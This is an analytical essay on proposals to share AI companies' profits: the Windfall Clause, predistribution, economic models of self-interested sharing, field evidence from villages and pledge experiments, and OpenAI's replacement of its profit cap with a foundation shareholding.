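On their reading, shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge the clause, and a court would be reluctant to take the money from innocent recipients later. Directors who signed when a windfall was already close would have a much weaker legal position, and the clause would also cost more by then. Laws differ between countries, and according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, several features of English law could make a clause difficult to enforce in the United Kingdom.

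### Whether any firm has signed

No major AI company had signed the Windfall Clause by the start of 2025. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was resolved as No. Evidence for the period since then is thinner. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, an online proposal for a small fee on the electricity that AI data centres use, Valenti, a self-described non-economist, remarks that the clause has "mostly sat on the shelf".

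Two corporate promises have resembled the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns as a precedent. Anthropic's pledge resembles one of their variants, in which a firm gives shares instead of cash. But the first 5% does not depend on a windfall, and the company has no obligation to give more.

No firm has signed the clause, which counts against the argument that signing is in a firm's interest. If signing cost less than a billion dollars on paper and no cash for years, and the goodwill and cheaper recruitment were worth much, at least one firm should have signed. Perhaps the leading firms thought the chance of a windfall was higher than 1%, which would have made signing expensive. They could also get some of the goodwill for free. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook endorsed the Asilomar principles, a list of aims for AI that includes shared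 prosperity, without any legal obligation to pay.

Competition may also have put firms off. A company that has signed can offer investors a smaller share of a very large profit than a rival that has not, so capital may move to the rival. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest addressing this by letting a firm give the windfall's recipients shares that rank behind those of new investors, but they also say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid perverse incentives like this.

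### Where solidarity may still be needed

Suppose that a firm does sign. Someone then has to decide who receives the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues treat the whole world as the natural default, while warning that political realities might get in the way. They leave open whether countries should receive equal shares, whether the money should follow population, and whether poorer countries should get more or be paid sooner. They sketch three possible distributors:

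- A fund whose experts pay for whatever projects do the most for human welfare.
- A trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.
- A fund that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

The expert fund would probably spend most of its money in the poorest countries, where a dollar does the most good. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people elsewhere to object to receiving nothing, so they suggest guaranteeing each country a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population. This concession to weak solidarity would win richer countries' consent by giving them money that would do more good elsewhere.

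They also hope to settle the terms early, while economic conditions are "calm". They argue that negotiation will be harder once some people are far richer and others resentful, and that negotiators in calm conditions are more likely to be able and willing to look beyond their parochial interests. Calm might help in two ways. If nobody knows who will win, each party has a selfish reason to agree to share, so solidarity isn't necessary. Calm might also bring out a concern for others that people already have. Only the second could work between people in Malawi and people in California, who don't face the same uncertainty because everyone already knows which countries have the leading AI companies.

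The hardest problem is getting the firm to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the rule of law might not hold against a firm that would be one of the most powerful agents in the world. It could outspend its opponents in court, look for loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They propose protections such as choosing a country with stable courts and giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. Even then, officials would have to be willing to enforce the clause for people who are mostly foreigners, and voters would have to support them or at least not object.

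### Crossing borders

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall would be more democratic than a contract and probably harder to escape. Their main argument for a contract is that it can send money across borders. Governments spend most of their tax revenue on their own citizens, even where the money would do more good abroad, which O'Keefe and colleagues attribute partly to parochial interests. A company can decide to pay people worldwide without first persuading a majority of voters.

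This is a real advantage when a firm signs, but the home government can still tax the money. O'Keefe and colleagues do not intend the clause to override taxation. They would let an independent body release a firm from the clause if a well-designed global tax replaced it, but not if a badly designed national tax did. A national government could pass its own tax without that body's permission.

Suppose the firm earning $5 trillion is American and owes $488 billion a year to people all over the world. Congress could offer to cancel the debt in return for a new tax of $400 billion. The firm would save $88 billion a year, and Americans would have $400 billion more to spend at home. Most of the people who lost money would live abroad and have no vote in American elections. Courts might strike down the law. Other countries might also retaliate, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to if a government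 seized a firm that had promised to share its profits globally. Even so, the firm and Congress have the most power over the contract, and both would gain by ending it.

Stopping a payment, however, takes more political effort than refusing to start one. Voters who would never approve a foreign aid budget of $488 billion might leave a company's contract alone, especially if the company also paid large taxes at home. They would only have to tolerate the payments, which would be easy if the company sent $55 million abroad but much harder if it sent half a trillion dollars a year while many of them were out of work. The clause probably avoids the need for solidarity across borders when payments are small, but for payments on the scale that motivated it, it mostly postpones that need until the home government wants the money.

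A home government might also support payments abroad for strategic reasons. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe AI benefit sharing as a form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, comparable to foreign aid. They think arguments from global justice barely influence decisions. Rivalry can substitute for solidarity, but it directs the money to countries that a great power wants as allies and may leave them dependent on that power.

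Their alternative is for poorer countries to bargain. India, for instance, is the largest market open to the big technology companies and the second largest for OpenAI, so it could demand access to advanced systems and the means to build its own as a condition of doing business. A country with a small market lacks this leverage on its own. Wiaterek and Snoeij recommend research into whether regional alliances could provide it.

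### Sharing before the wealth concentrates

Other critics think the clause starts too late. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an August 2024 post for the Collective Intelligence Project, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that by the time a firm reaches the 20% band, when its profits exceed 1% of world output, it may be able to overturn or ignore its promise. Huang and Manning also doubt that governments would let a company grow so large. The United States broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world output.

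A break-up would also eliminate most of the donation, because the schedule applies to each firm's profits separately. In 2025 a single firm with profits of 2% of world output would have owed about $247 billion. Four firms with 0.5% each would have owed about $19 billion in total on the same combined profits.

The Collective Intelligence Project post understates the donation the clause would require. It says a firm with profits of 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but that figure is a share of world output. The firm would donate about 18% of its profits. This doesn't affect the argument about power, since the firm would keep the other 82%.

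Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, recommend predistribution, which means giving people skills, technology and property early enough for them to earn their own share. One of their examples is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and helped them buy houses and start businesses. For AI they suggest an allowance of computing power for every citizen, lower prices in poorer regions, and public funds that own shares in AI companies. They expect people who own part of the AI economy to be better able to defend their position than people who live on payments from it. If so, predistribution gives people bargaining power, and sharing would later depend less on the goodwill of the rich.

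But someone must also pay for predistribution, and before the windfall exists. Under the GI Bill, Americans paid for benefits for other Americans who had served in a war, so the programme had about as much prior solidarity behind it as a transfer can have. For poorer countries, Huang and Manning propose funds financed jointly by governments, development agencies and technology companies, but why those payers would agree is again unclear. The boundary between predistribution and redistribution is also unclear. Liu argues in *Defining Predistribution* that the concept is ill-defined, and the GI Bill illustrates her point, since the government spent public money on benefits for a particular group.

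O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism when they considered a fund that would buy shares in AI companies straight away. They granted that it would get firms used to sharing from the start, but replied that a firm is more likely to have to meet an early obligation, so it costs more in expectation and fewer firms will accept it. The main difficulty in designing any such promise is that a high threshold makes the clause cheap enough to sign, but also lets the firm become extremely powerful before it has to pay anything substantial.

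The Windfall Trust, an organisation that shares its name with one of the three distributors sketched in 2020, has looked for stronger versions. Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, thinks that the original clause is probably insufficient, because firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits so as to stay below a threshold. For her global dividend she considers several other sources of money:

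- Shares in AI companies, which are harder to conceal than profits.
- A charge on companies that replace many of their workers, as a condition of access to advanced AI.
- Taxes on gains from AI, part of which governments would send to an international fund.

She also suggests that the public could give AI companies the exemptions they want from copyright law in exchange for a secure income. This trade needs no solidarity, but governments would have to bargain on behalf of the whole world, not only their own citizens.

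Yelizarova gives two precedents for paying people a dividend as a right. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from oil revenue. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino income, and tribal law protects the payments. But in both cases the recipients already belonged to a political community with its own government, and a global dividend would have to create the entitlement without one.

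She wants a plan to be ready when a crisis comes. Her example is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where 44 countries, under pressure from war and depression, agreed to set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But those institutions mainly lend money, so Bretton Woods is good evidence that a crisis can produce international cooperation, but weaker evidence that it can produce large gifts.

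Katya Klinova, who works on AI for development at the United Nations and advises the Windfall Trust, writes that all plans for redistribution share a weakness, which is that they rely on the "willingness of powerful actors to continuously share broadly". She wants to combine redistribution with AI that people in poorer countries help to design for their own problems. Examples include developing drugs for diseases that the pharmaceutical industry neglects and building tools for the small informal businesses where many of them work. Dividends stop if donors lose interest, but a new drug or a trained engineer remains useful. Some of these projects would never make a profit, so they too would need governments or philanthropists willing to pay, although for much smaller sums.

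## What self-interest can sustain: two models and some evidence

The lasting willingness to share that Klinova doubts might come from self-interest, if each powerful actor expects to need the others' help one day.

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a person with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place would choose the society with the highest average well-being. An extra hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so even a selfish chooser would favour a good deal of redistribution. But Harsanyi's equal chance is imaginary, like Rawls's veil of ignorance, so a shareholder in California can accept the thought experiment and still know that she will never be a farmer in Malawi.

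In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock based their argument on uncertainty that people really face. Citizens who write a constitution choose rules that may last for decades, and few of them can tell how rich they or their children will be over that time. Buchanan and Tullock thought selfish citizens might therefore agree to some redistribution to insure their own incomes.

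Suppose a fair coin decides which of two parties gets an income of 3 and which gets 1. Let the logarithm of income measure well-being, so that doubling an income is worth the same to a rich party as to a poor one. The gamble is worth ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 1 = 0.549 to each party, the same as a certain income of 1.73. An agreement to share equally guarantees each party 2, so both should sign it even if neither cares about the other.

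This result depends on the odds. A party that puts its own chance of winning above 63% would rather gamble than split equally. At 80% it would want a guaranteed 2.41, while a rival with a 20% chance would settle for 1.25, so they could still agree on an unequal division. If one party is certain to win, they cannot strike a bargain, because the other has no possible winnings to offer. Rival AI companies may be uncertain enough about which of them will win to insure one another, but there is too little uncertainty between California and Malawi for them to do the same.

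### Why the winner would keep paying

After the coin lands, the winner would be better off today if it kept everything. Under what economists call limited commitment, nobody can force a party to keep a sharing agreement, so the agreement lasts only while each party prefers to stay in. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, worked out how much two self-interested households could share under these conditions. The households can share because they face the same choice repeatedly, and this year's winner may lose next year.

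Suppose that the parties toss the coin every year, and that if either refuses to pay, they never share again. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values well-being next year at 90% of the same well-being now. For a winner with discount factor *d*, the calculation is as follows:

- Paying costs ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405 today.
- Staying in the arrangement gains ln 2 − ½ ln 3 = 0.144 in an average later year.
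- All those later gains together are worth 0.144 × *d*/(1 − *d*) today.

The winner pays if the later gains are worth at least 0.405, which requires a discount factor of about 0.74 or more. The estimate of the Windfall Clause's cost uses a discount rate of 10% a year. A firm with that rate would have a discount factor of 0.9 and would pay.

Less patient parties can still share a little. With a discount factor of 0.6, a selfish winner would hand over at most about 0.4 a year instead of 1, and at 0.5 or below, nothing. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proved more generally that if the parties are patient enough, the best arrangement they can sustain eventually pools their risks completely. Otherwise, even the best arrangement leaves each of them bearing some risk alone.

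Now suppose each party also cares about the other's well-being, with a weight of 0.2 against its own. The winner's net loss from paying falls to 0.405 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.267, because it takes some satisfaction in the loser's gain. The benefit of continuing rises to 1.2 × 0.144 = 0.173 a year. Equal sharing now requires a discount factor of only about 0.61. A weight of 0.2 would be too weak to make the winner give anything if there were no future to consider, but it makes an arrangement based mainly on self-interest noticeably more robust.

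### If the winner stays the winner

Suppose instead that the parties toss the coin once, and the winner receives 3 every year for ever. Before the toss, both would still sign an agreement to share. But afterwards the winner gets 3 a year by breaking the agreement and only 2 by keeping it. Since the winner will never need the loser's help, a selfish winner won't pay, however patient they are.

Without enforcement, what the winner gives depends on how much it cares about the loser. The first small gift lowers the winner's well-being by a third as much as it raises the loser's, because the winner has three times the income. The winner therefore gives nothing unless it puts a weight of more than 1/3 on the loser's well-being, relative to its own. If its only options were an equal split and no gift, it would split equally at a weight of about 0.58 or more. If it could give any amount, it would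 give a third of a unit at a weight of 0.5, and would split equally only if it cared about the loser as much as about itself.

The larger the gap, the less the winner has to care about the loser to give. If the winner had 300 and the loser 1, any weight above 1/300 would lead to a gift, and a weight of 0.2 would lead to a gift of 49, about a sixth of the winner's income. A winner with a very large AI fortune might therefore share some of it out of only slight concern for the recipients. However, the average income in a rich country is many times that in the poorest countries, and rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in aid. If their governments weigh costs and benefits at all like the winner in this example, the weight they put on foreigners must be tiny.

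Most real leads lie between a new toss every year and a single toss. The table below shows how patient two selfish parties would have to be to keep sharing equally, depending on how likely the lead is to change hands.

| Chance that the lead changes hands each year | Discount factor needed for equal sharing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.993 |
| 0% | No discount factor is high enough |

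With a discount factor of 0.9, a leader would share equally only if it had at least a 16% chance of losing the lead each year, which means leads would last about six years or less on average. Competition between AI companies may look like this for a while, since they have repeatedly overtaken one another. The fortune that the Windfall Clause was meant to share looks more like the single toss. The estimate of the clause's cost assumed that profits would never end, and a firm might keep such a lead if its AI helped it build better AI. The single toss fits the relation between rich and poor countries even better, and there the outcome is already known.

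The threat to stop sharing with a defaulter may also be weaker than these figures suggest, because a party that carries it out loses its own insurance too. Both would gain by forgiving the default and starting again, and a winner who expects forgiveness has less reason to pay. The example also leaves out saving. A company that can save a few years of enormous profits has less need for a rival's help later.

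The economist Marcel Fafchamps observes that informal solidarity tends to emerge where people might not survive without mutual insurance. He quotes the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard, who thought that scarcity made people generous. By that reasoning, a company or country with a secure AI fortune has unusually little reason to join a mutual aid scheme.

### Evidence from villages

Farming villages are a good place to test these ideas because households there face large risks, often with no insurance company or court to turn to. Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, studied about 40 households in each of three villages in southern India between 1975 and 1984. Their incomes were very uncertain. In Aurepalle, one of the villages, the standard deviation of the profit from a plot of castor, a cash crop, was about as large as the average profit.

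Townsend reasoned that if a village pooled its risks completely, a household's consumption would follow the village average, whatever its own harvest that year. He compared each household's spending on food, cooking oil and clothing with the village average, and measured how much of the difference the household's own income explained. A value of 0 would mean full insurance, and 1 would mean that consumption rose and fell one-for-one with the household's income.

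The data were inconsistent with full insurance, but not by much. When a household's total income or crop profits fell by 100 rupees, its consumption fell by about 5 rupees in the median estimate and 14 in the highest. For wages and for income from handicrafts or animals, the median estimate was 11 rupees. The landless were less well protected, particularly in Aurepalle, where the estimate was about 36 rupees for them and 4 for farmers.

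Townsend deliberately looked at the combined result of everything a household could do, including storing grain, selling bullocks, borrowing and receiving gifts, so his estimates cannot show how much of the protection came from sharing between neighbours. The villages also had advantages that an international agreement would lack. Many families had lived there for generations, people knew a fair amount about one another's harvests, and the villages had their own ways of enforcing contracts.

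Ligon, Thomas and Worrall propose in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* that limited commitment may explain why the insurance was incomplete. Townsend reports annual interest rates of 18% to 60% in the villages. A household that discounted the future at those rates would have a discount factor from about 0.85 down to 0.63, a range that includes the 0.74 needed in the coin-toss example. This comparison is rough because lenders also charge for the risk that borrowers won't repay.

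None of this shows whether villagers help one another out of self-interest or because they care. Foster and Rosenzweig (2001), in *Imperfect Commitment, Altruism, And The Family*, tried to separate the two motives by adding altruism to a model of limited commitment and testing it on three sets of household data from rural South Asia. In theory, altruism could strengthen or weaken sharing. It makes a winner more willing to pay, but it also weakens the punishment for default, because an altruistic partner may go on helping anyway.

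The coin-toss example shows both effects. If each party gives the other's well-being a weight of 0.5, the winner would still hand over a third of a unit after the arrangement had collapsed. Equal sharing then requires a discount factor of about 0.49, whereas 0.21 would be enough if all gifts stopped after a default. Altruism weakens the threat of ending the arrangement, but it still makes sharing easier than between selfish parties, who need 0.74. Foster and Rosenzweig found the same overall effect in their data. The inability to make binding promises limited transfers considerably, even within families, and altruism relaxed that limit.

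A field experiment in Ghana provides more direct evidence that people give without expecting a return. In 2009 researchers held four rounds of lotteries in four farming communities of about 70 households each. They gave out 320 prizes, half in cash and half in livestock. The largest was worth a month's food for a family of five. They announced half of the prizes publicly and gave the other half in secret.

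In *Altruism, Insurance, and Costly Solidarity Commitments*, Barrett, Nourani and colleagues (2019) found that villagers who won cash in secret gave part of it away, mostly to the neediest people they knew, who were often not relatives. A selfish winner would have had no reason to share, since nobody could punish her for keeping a prize they didn't know about. The secret winners' gifts were also larger on average than those of public winners. Public winners with very large networks stopped giving, which Barrett and colleagues explain by the number of people who could ask them for a share. An AI company that announced a fortune would face far more claimants than these villagers did, though it could also afford to pay many more of them.

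These villagers gave to people they knew. Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2018), in *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, tested whether social closeness matters by running games for substantial sums of money in 34 Indian villages. They randomized both who was paired with whom and whether the pair's agreement was enforced. Socially close pairs cooperated even without enforcement, while distant pairs did not. This supports part of the circularity objection, that sharing between strangers fails when it depends only on goodwill. It also suggests that enforcement can substitute for closeness.

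In a related experiment, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2014), in *Social Structure and Institutional Design*, gave some pairs a third person who could watch or punish them. The third person helped most when the partners were socially distant, but the power to punish worked only if he or she was important in the village. It is hard to think of anyone important enough to both the company and the recipients to enforce a promise to share AI wealth across the world.

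### A race between AI firms

Unlike villagers, whose risk comes from the weather, competitors in an AI race create much of the danger themselves, which gives them another selfish reason to agree on sharing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, extends a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

Each firm has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and every bit of safety takes the same amount off its capability. The firm with the most capability left wins the race. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

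A disaster is worth 0 to every firm, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. How much a firm values a rival's safe win depends on what Bova, Müller and Harack call enmity. If enmity is 0, a firm values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and if it is 1, the firm considers that win as bad as a disaster. They add a similar measure for the Windfall Clause, donation enmity, which ranges from 0, where a firm values money it gives away as much as money it keeps, to 1, where it considers donated money worthless.

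The race is dangerous because a firm that is behind can overtake by cutting safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, its rival could choose a safety level just under 0.75 and win. That would be worth almost 0.75 to the rival, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. The leader must reduce its own safety to 0.5 before the rival stops wanting to overtake.

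With two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety averages 0.77. If there is no disaster, one firm gets 1 and the other gets 0.5, an average of 0.75. Before the race, each firm can therefore expect 0.77 × 0.75 = 0.58.

Suppose both firms pledge all their winnings. The money goes to the same good causes whoever wins, so neither firm has any reason to overtake the other, and the winner can choose full safety. Each firm then gets 1 minus its donation enmity, which beats 0.58 only if donation enmity is at most about 0.42. A firm will therefore pledge everything if it values a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more.

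If donation enmity is 1, no pledge is worthwhile. A partial pledge would reduce the value of winning and the value of losing in the same proportion, so the rival would be just as tempted to overtake. The firms would give up money without making the race safer.

A firm in a more dangerous race can care less about the recipients and still pledge everything, because it has more reason to fear disaster, but it must always care somewhat. With five firms instead of two, and the same values otherwise, each firm can expect only about 0.33 without a clause, so it would pledge everything even if it valued a donated dollar at 33 cents. With two firms and enmity of 1, that minimum value is 29 cents.

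A firm could value its donations for the goodwill they bring, or choose recipients whom its managers already care about. A firm that valued a dollar given to American schools at 70 cents and a dollar given to Malawian farmers at 20 cents would pledge everything to the schools and nothing to the farmers. The model can explain why a firm would give money away only if we assume that the firm already cares where it goes. For recipients in poor countries, that means assuming part of what is missing according to the circularity objection.

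Bova, Müller and Harack also conclude that firms would rarely want to leave the clause during the race, even after they learn how capable everyone is. This is plausible when the race is close, because the leader needs the pledge to stop its rival from cutting safety, but less plausible when one firm is well ahead.

In the two-firm example, the leader is ahead by at least 0.5 in about 56% of races. It can then choose full safety and still win, so a pledge costs it money without protecting it from anything. A leader that had pledged everything and valued a donated dollar at 80 cents would prefer the pledge to no clause in only about 36% of races. Bova, Müller and Harack reach their more optimistic conclusion by averaging the highest donation enmity that leaders could tolerate. In that average, they count a fully safe leader as able to tolerate 0.5, although by their own conditions the only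 clause that suits such a leader pledges nothing.

The model also largely assumes that the winner pays after the race. By then the AI exists and the danger has passed, so any firm with donation enmity above 0 would rather keep the money than donate it. Like the winner of a single coin toss, the firm has no later round to worry about. If its rivals foresee this, the pledge won't make them race more carefully. The safety benefit gives firms a reason to sign a contract, but somebody else has to enforce it.

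### Pledges before and after a win

Both models assume that people know what they want and stick to it. But people may be more generous with money they have not yet won, and some may feel bound by a promise that nobody enforces. *Ex-ante Commitments to “Give if you Win” Exceed Donations After a Win* (Kellner, Reinstein and Riener, 2018) reports five experiments that tested this with 1,363 participants, mostly students in Britain and Germany. Participants could win small prizes, usually worth £10 to £20. The researchers asked some of them to pledge part of any prize to charity before they knew whether they had won, and asked others to donate after they had won.

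Across the five experiments, people asked beforehand were 23% more likely to give than people asked after a win, and they committed 25% more, about 17% of the prize instead of 14%. If people cared only about outcomes, the timing would make no difference. The effect was largest among British adults who were not students, of whom 60% pledged when asked beforehand and 40% donated when asked after a win. In two of the larger student experiments, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

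Kellner and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who have just won may already think of the prize as theirs, so giving some away feels like a loss. A pledge also lets people show themselves or others that they are generous, though they may never have to pay. The signalling explanation implies that people should pledge more when they are less likely to win. But participants with a 10% chance did not pledge significantly more than those with a 50% chance, and their estimated pledge was lower.

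The results support asking AI companies early, but the effect is modest. Early pledging raised the amount by a quarter, and more than half the participants still gave nothing. The others gave to charities such as Oxfam and the British Heart Foundation, from which most could expect nothing in return, so early pledging added to generosity they already had.

The evidence on whether people keep such pledges is mixed. In the experiment with British adults, the researchers unexpectedly let winners change their minds, and of the 30 who had pledged, none reduced the amount and 4 increased it. In an experiment tied to Valentine's Day cards, winners had to make the donation themselves, and only 12 of the 20 who had pledged did so. Kellner and colleagues also describe a study by Andreoni and Serra-Garcia in which students pledged $5 and could reconsider a week later. Nearly half backed out, though the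 wording had invited them to treat the pledge as provisional.

The winners who all kept their word had pledged only minutes earlier, and their donations went through by default. A company that had pledged part of an AI fortune might have ten years to reconsider, and it would have lawyers to help. The sums would be billions of times larger.

The Founders Pledge comes closer to what an AI company would face. Entrepreneurs who join it legally bind themselves to donate a share of what they personally receive if they sell their company. By March 2018, according to Kellner and colleagues, it had recorded 1,200 pledges worth $419 million, and 31 donations worth $13 million after a sale. Most founders had probably not sold their companies yet, so the gap does not mean that they broke their promises. But these founders choose the cause themselves and accept legal enforcement from the start, so even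 perfect compliance would not show that they would pay strangers chosen by someone else, or that they would pay without a contract.

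## OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

In 2019, OpenAI agreed by contract to cap what its investors could earn and reserve everything above the cap for a nonprofit. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI replaced the cap with an ordinary shareholding for the nonprofit in October 2025, while the company was still losing money, so the cap never produced a payment. Its history is still the clearest test so far of whether an AI company will keep a promise to share once the promise starts to look expensive.

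### How the cap worked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and within a few years its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power. As a compromise, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to an agreed limit, and the nonprofit would own the rest. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from it.

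OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the company negotiated the cap with each of them, and its chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in single digits. If an investor put in $10 million at a multiple of 7, the nonprofit would own any returns above $70 million.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its members could own a stake, and those members could not vote on payouts to investors. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. But OpenAI also warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would grow more than sixfold in ten years.

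A cap and a shareholding give the nonprofit money in different circumstances. Suppose investors and employees could together receive at most $1 trillion, an invented figure. Under the cap, the nonprofit would receive everything above that amount, as under a Windfall Clause with a top rate of 100%. With a 26% shareholding, it would receive 26 cents of every dollar distributed.

| Total profit paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
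|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than under the cap up to about $1.35 trillion, where the two are equal. Above that, the cap soon gives it several times as much.

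### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated social purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would receive shares and give up control. OpenAI said that investors supplying such large sums wanted conventional equity. Some of them could insist on the change because the terms of a $40 billion funding round in 2025, led by the Japanese firm SoftBank, allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

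Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a rival, had already sued. Charities in California asked the state's attorney general to intervene. In April 2025 a group including former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging the authorities to stop the plan.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had far more power than these critics. Both supervise charities and can go to court if a charity gives up its property too cheaply or lets insiders profit from it. In May 2025, after talks with their offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it kept its plan to end the cap.

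The two attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the revised plan. In return, OpenAI accepted that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, that those directors would consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and that the company would stay in California. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued those shares at about $130 billion and said the foundation would get more if the company reached a valuation milestone. He credited the talks with the attorneys general with improving the result.

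The opposition preserved the nonprofit's control and probably helped it get a large stake, but it did not save the promise that if OpenAI made an extreme fortune, the public would receive nearly all of it.

### Whether the exchange was a good one

Altman defended the change in May 2025, writing that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Taylor emphasised that the foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, the foundation would have had to wait until investors had taken their full return, but now it can sell shares or borrow against them much sooner.

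Altman's argument has a weakness. If competition will keep profits down, the cap would rarely have applied, and investors had little reason to insist on removing it. Their insistence suggests that they thought very large returns were a real possibility. This objection is weaker for the later investors, whose single-digit caps might have applied even if OpenAI became only one of several very successful companies.

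Critics reply that the public lost the largest gains, which were the reason for the cap. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and employees. If so, the nonprofit gave up most of what it had in the exchange. Suppose the company in the table will pay out either $0.5 trillion or $10 trillion. The cap is then worth more to the nonprofit than the shares if the chance of the larger payout is above about 2%.

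This calculation assumes that OpenAI would do equally well under either arrangement, which OpenAI denies. If shares let OpenAI raise enough money for a 10% chance of paying out $10 trillion, they are worth $377 billion to the nonprofit on average. The cap would be worth less than that only if it reduced the chance of success below about 4%. Ending the cap was therefore good for the public only if the cap would have severely held OpenAI back, or if the public benefits much more from money that arrives early.

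The foundation's rights to further shares recover part of the loss. OpenAI has described the milestone as a more than tenfold rise in its share price after 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion or more. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times on the foundation's tax filing, puts the value of these rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $140.2 billion for the shares the foundation already owned. Even with the rights, the foundation would hold a fraction of an extreme fortune rather than nearly all of it.

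### What the foundation has paid, and to whom

The nonprofit had become very small while the company grew. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the company took over most of the work. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024.

When it received the new shares, the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the money. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the foundation planned to grant at least $1 billion that year. At $1 billion a year, granting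 the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million, roughly a four-thousandth of the $167 billion in shares and rights that it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair, since it had owned the shares for only two months. By early December 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their endowment each year. On $167 billion, 5% would be more than $8 billion.

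Most of the grants with a clear destination have gone to organisations in the United States. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Foundation Launches Fund To Support Nonprofits Advancing AI* reported grants of $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits in December 2025, which would be almost everything the foundation gave that year. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C., including a jazz workshop in Nashville and a legal aid office in Bakersfield.

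The OpenAI Foundation's clearest commitment to poorer countries is the $60 million described in its *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*. The money will pay for weather and crop disease forecasts for 100 million farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa over three years, at a cost of 60 cents per farmer. Randomised trials suggest that such forecasts can raise farmers' incomes, so the benefit may be much larger than the cost. Part of the money goes to American universities that will help national weather services adapt the AI models.

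Two joint programmes also reach other countries. Observer's *Bill Gates and OpenAI Join Forces to Launch A.I. Health Program* (2026) described a $50 million project by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation for clinics in Africa, starting in Rwanda. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation have invited cities around the world to apply for help from a $50 million partnership on public services. Even if OpenAI and its foundation paid for both in full, these programmes and the farmers' forecasts would cost them $160 million, about 0.1% of the foundation's holdings.

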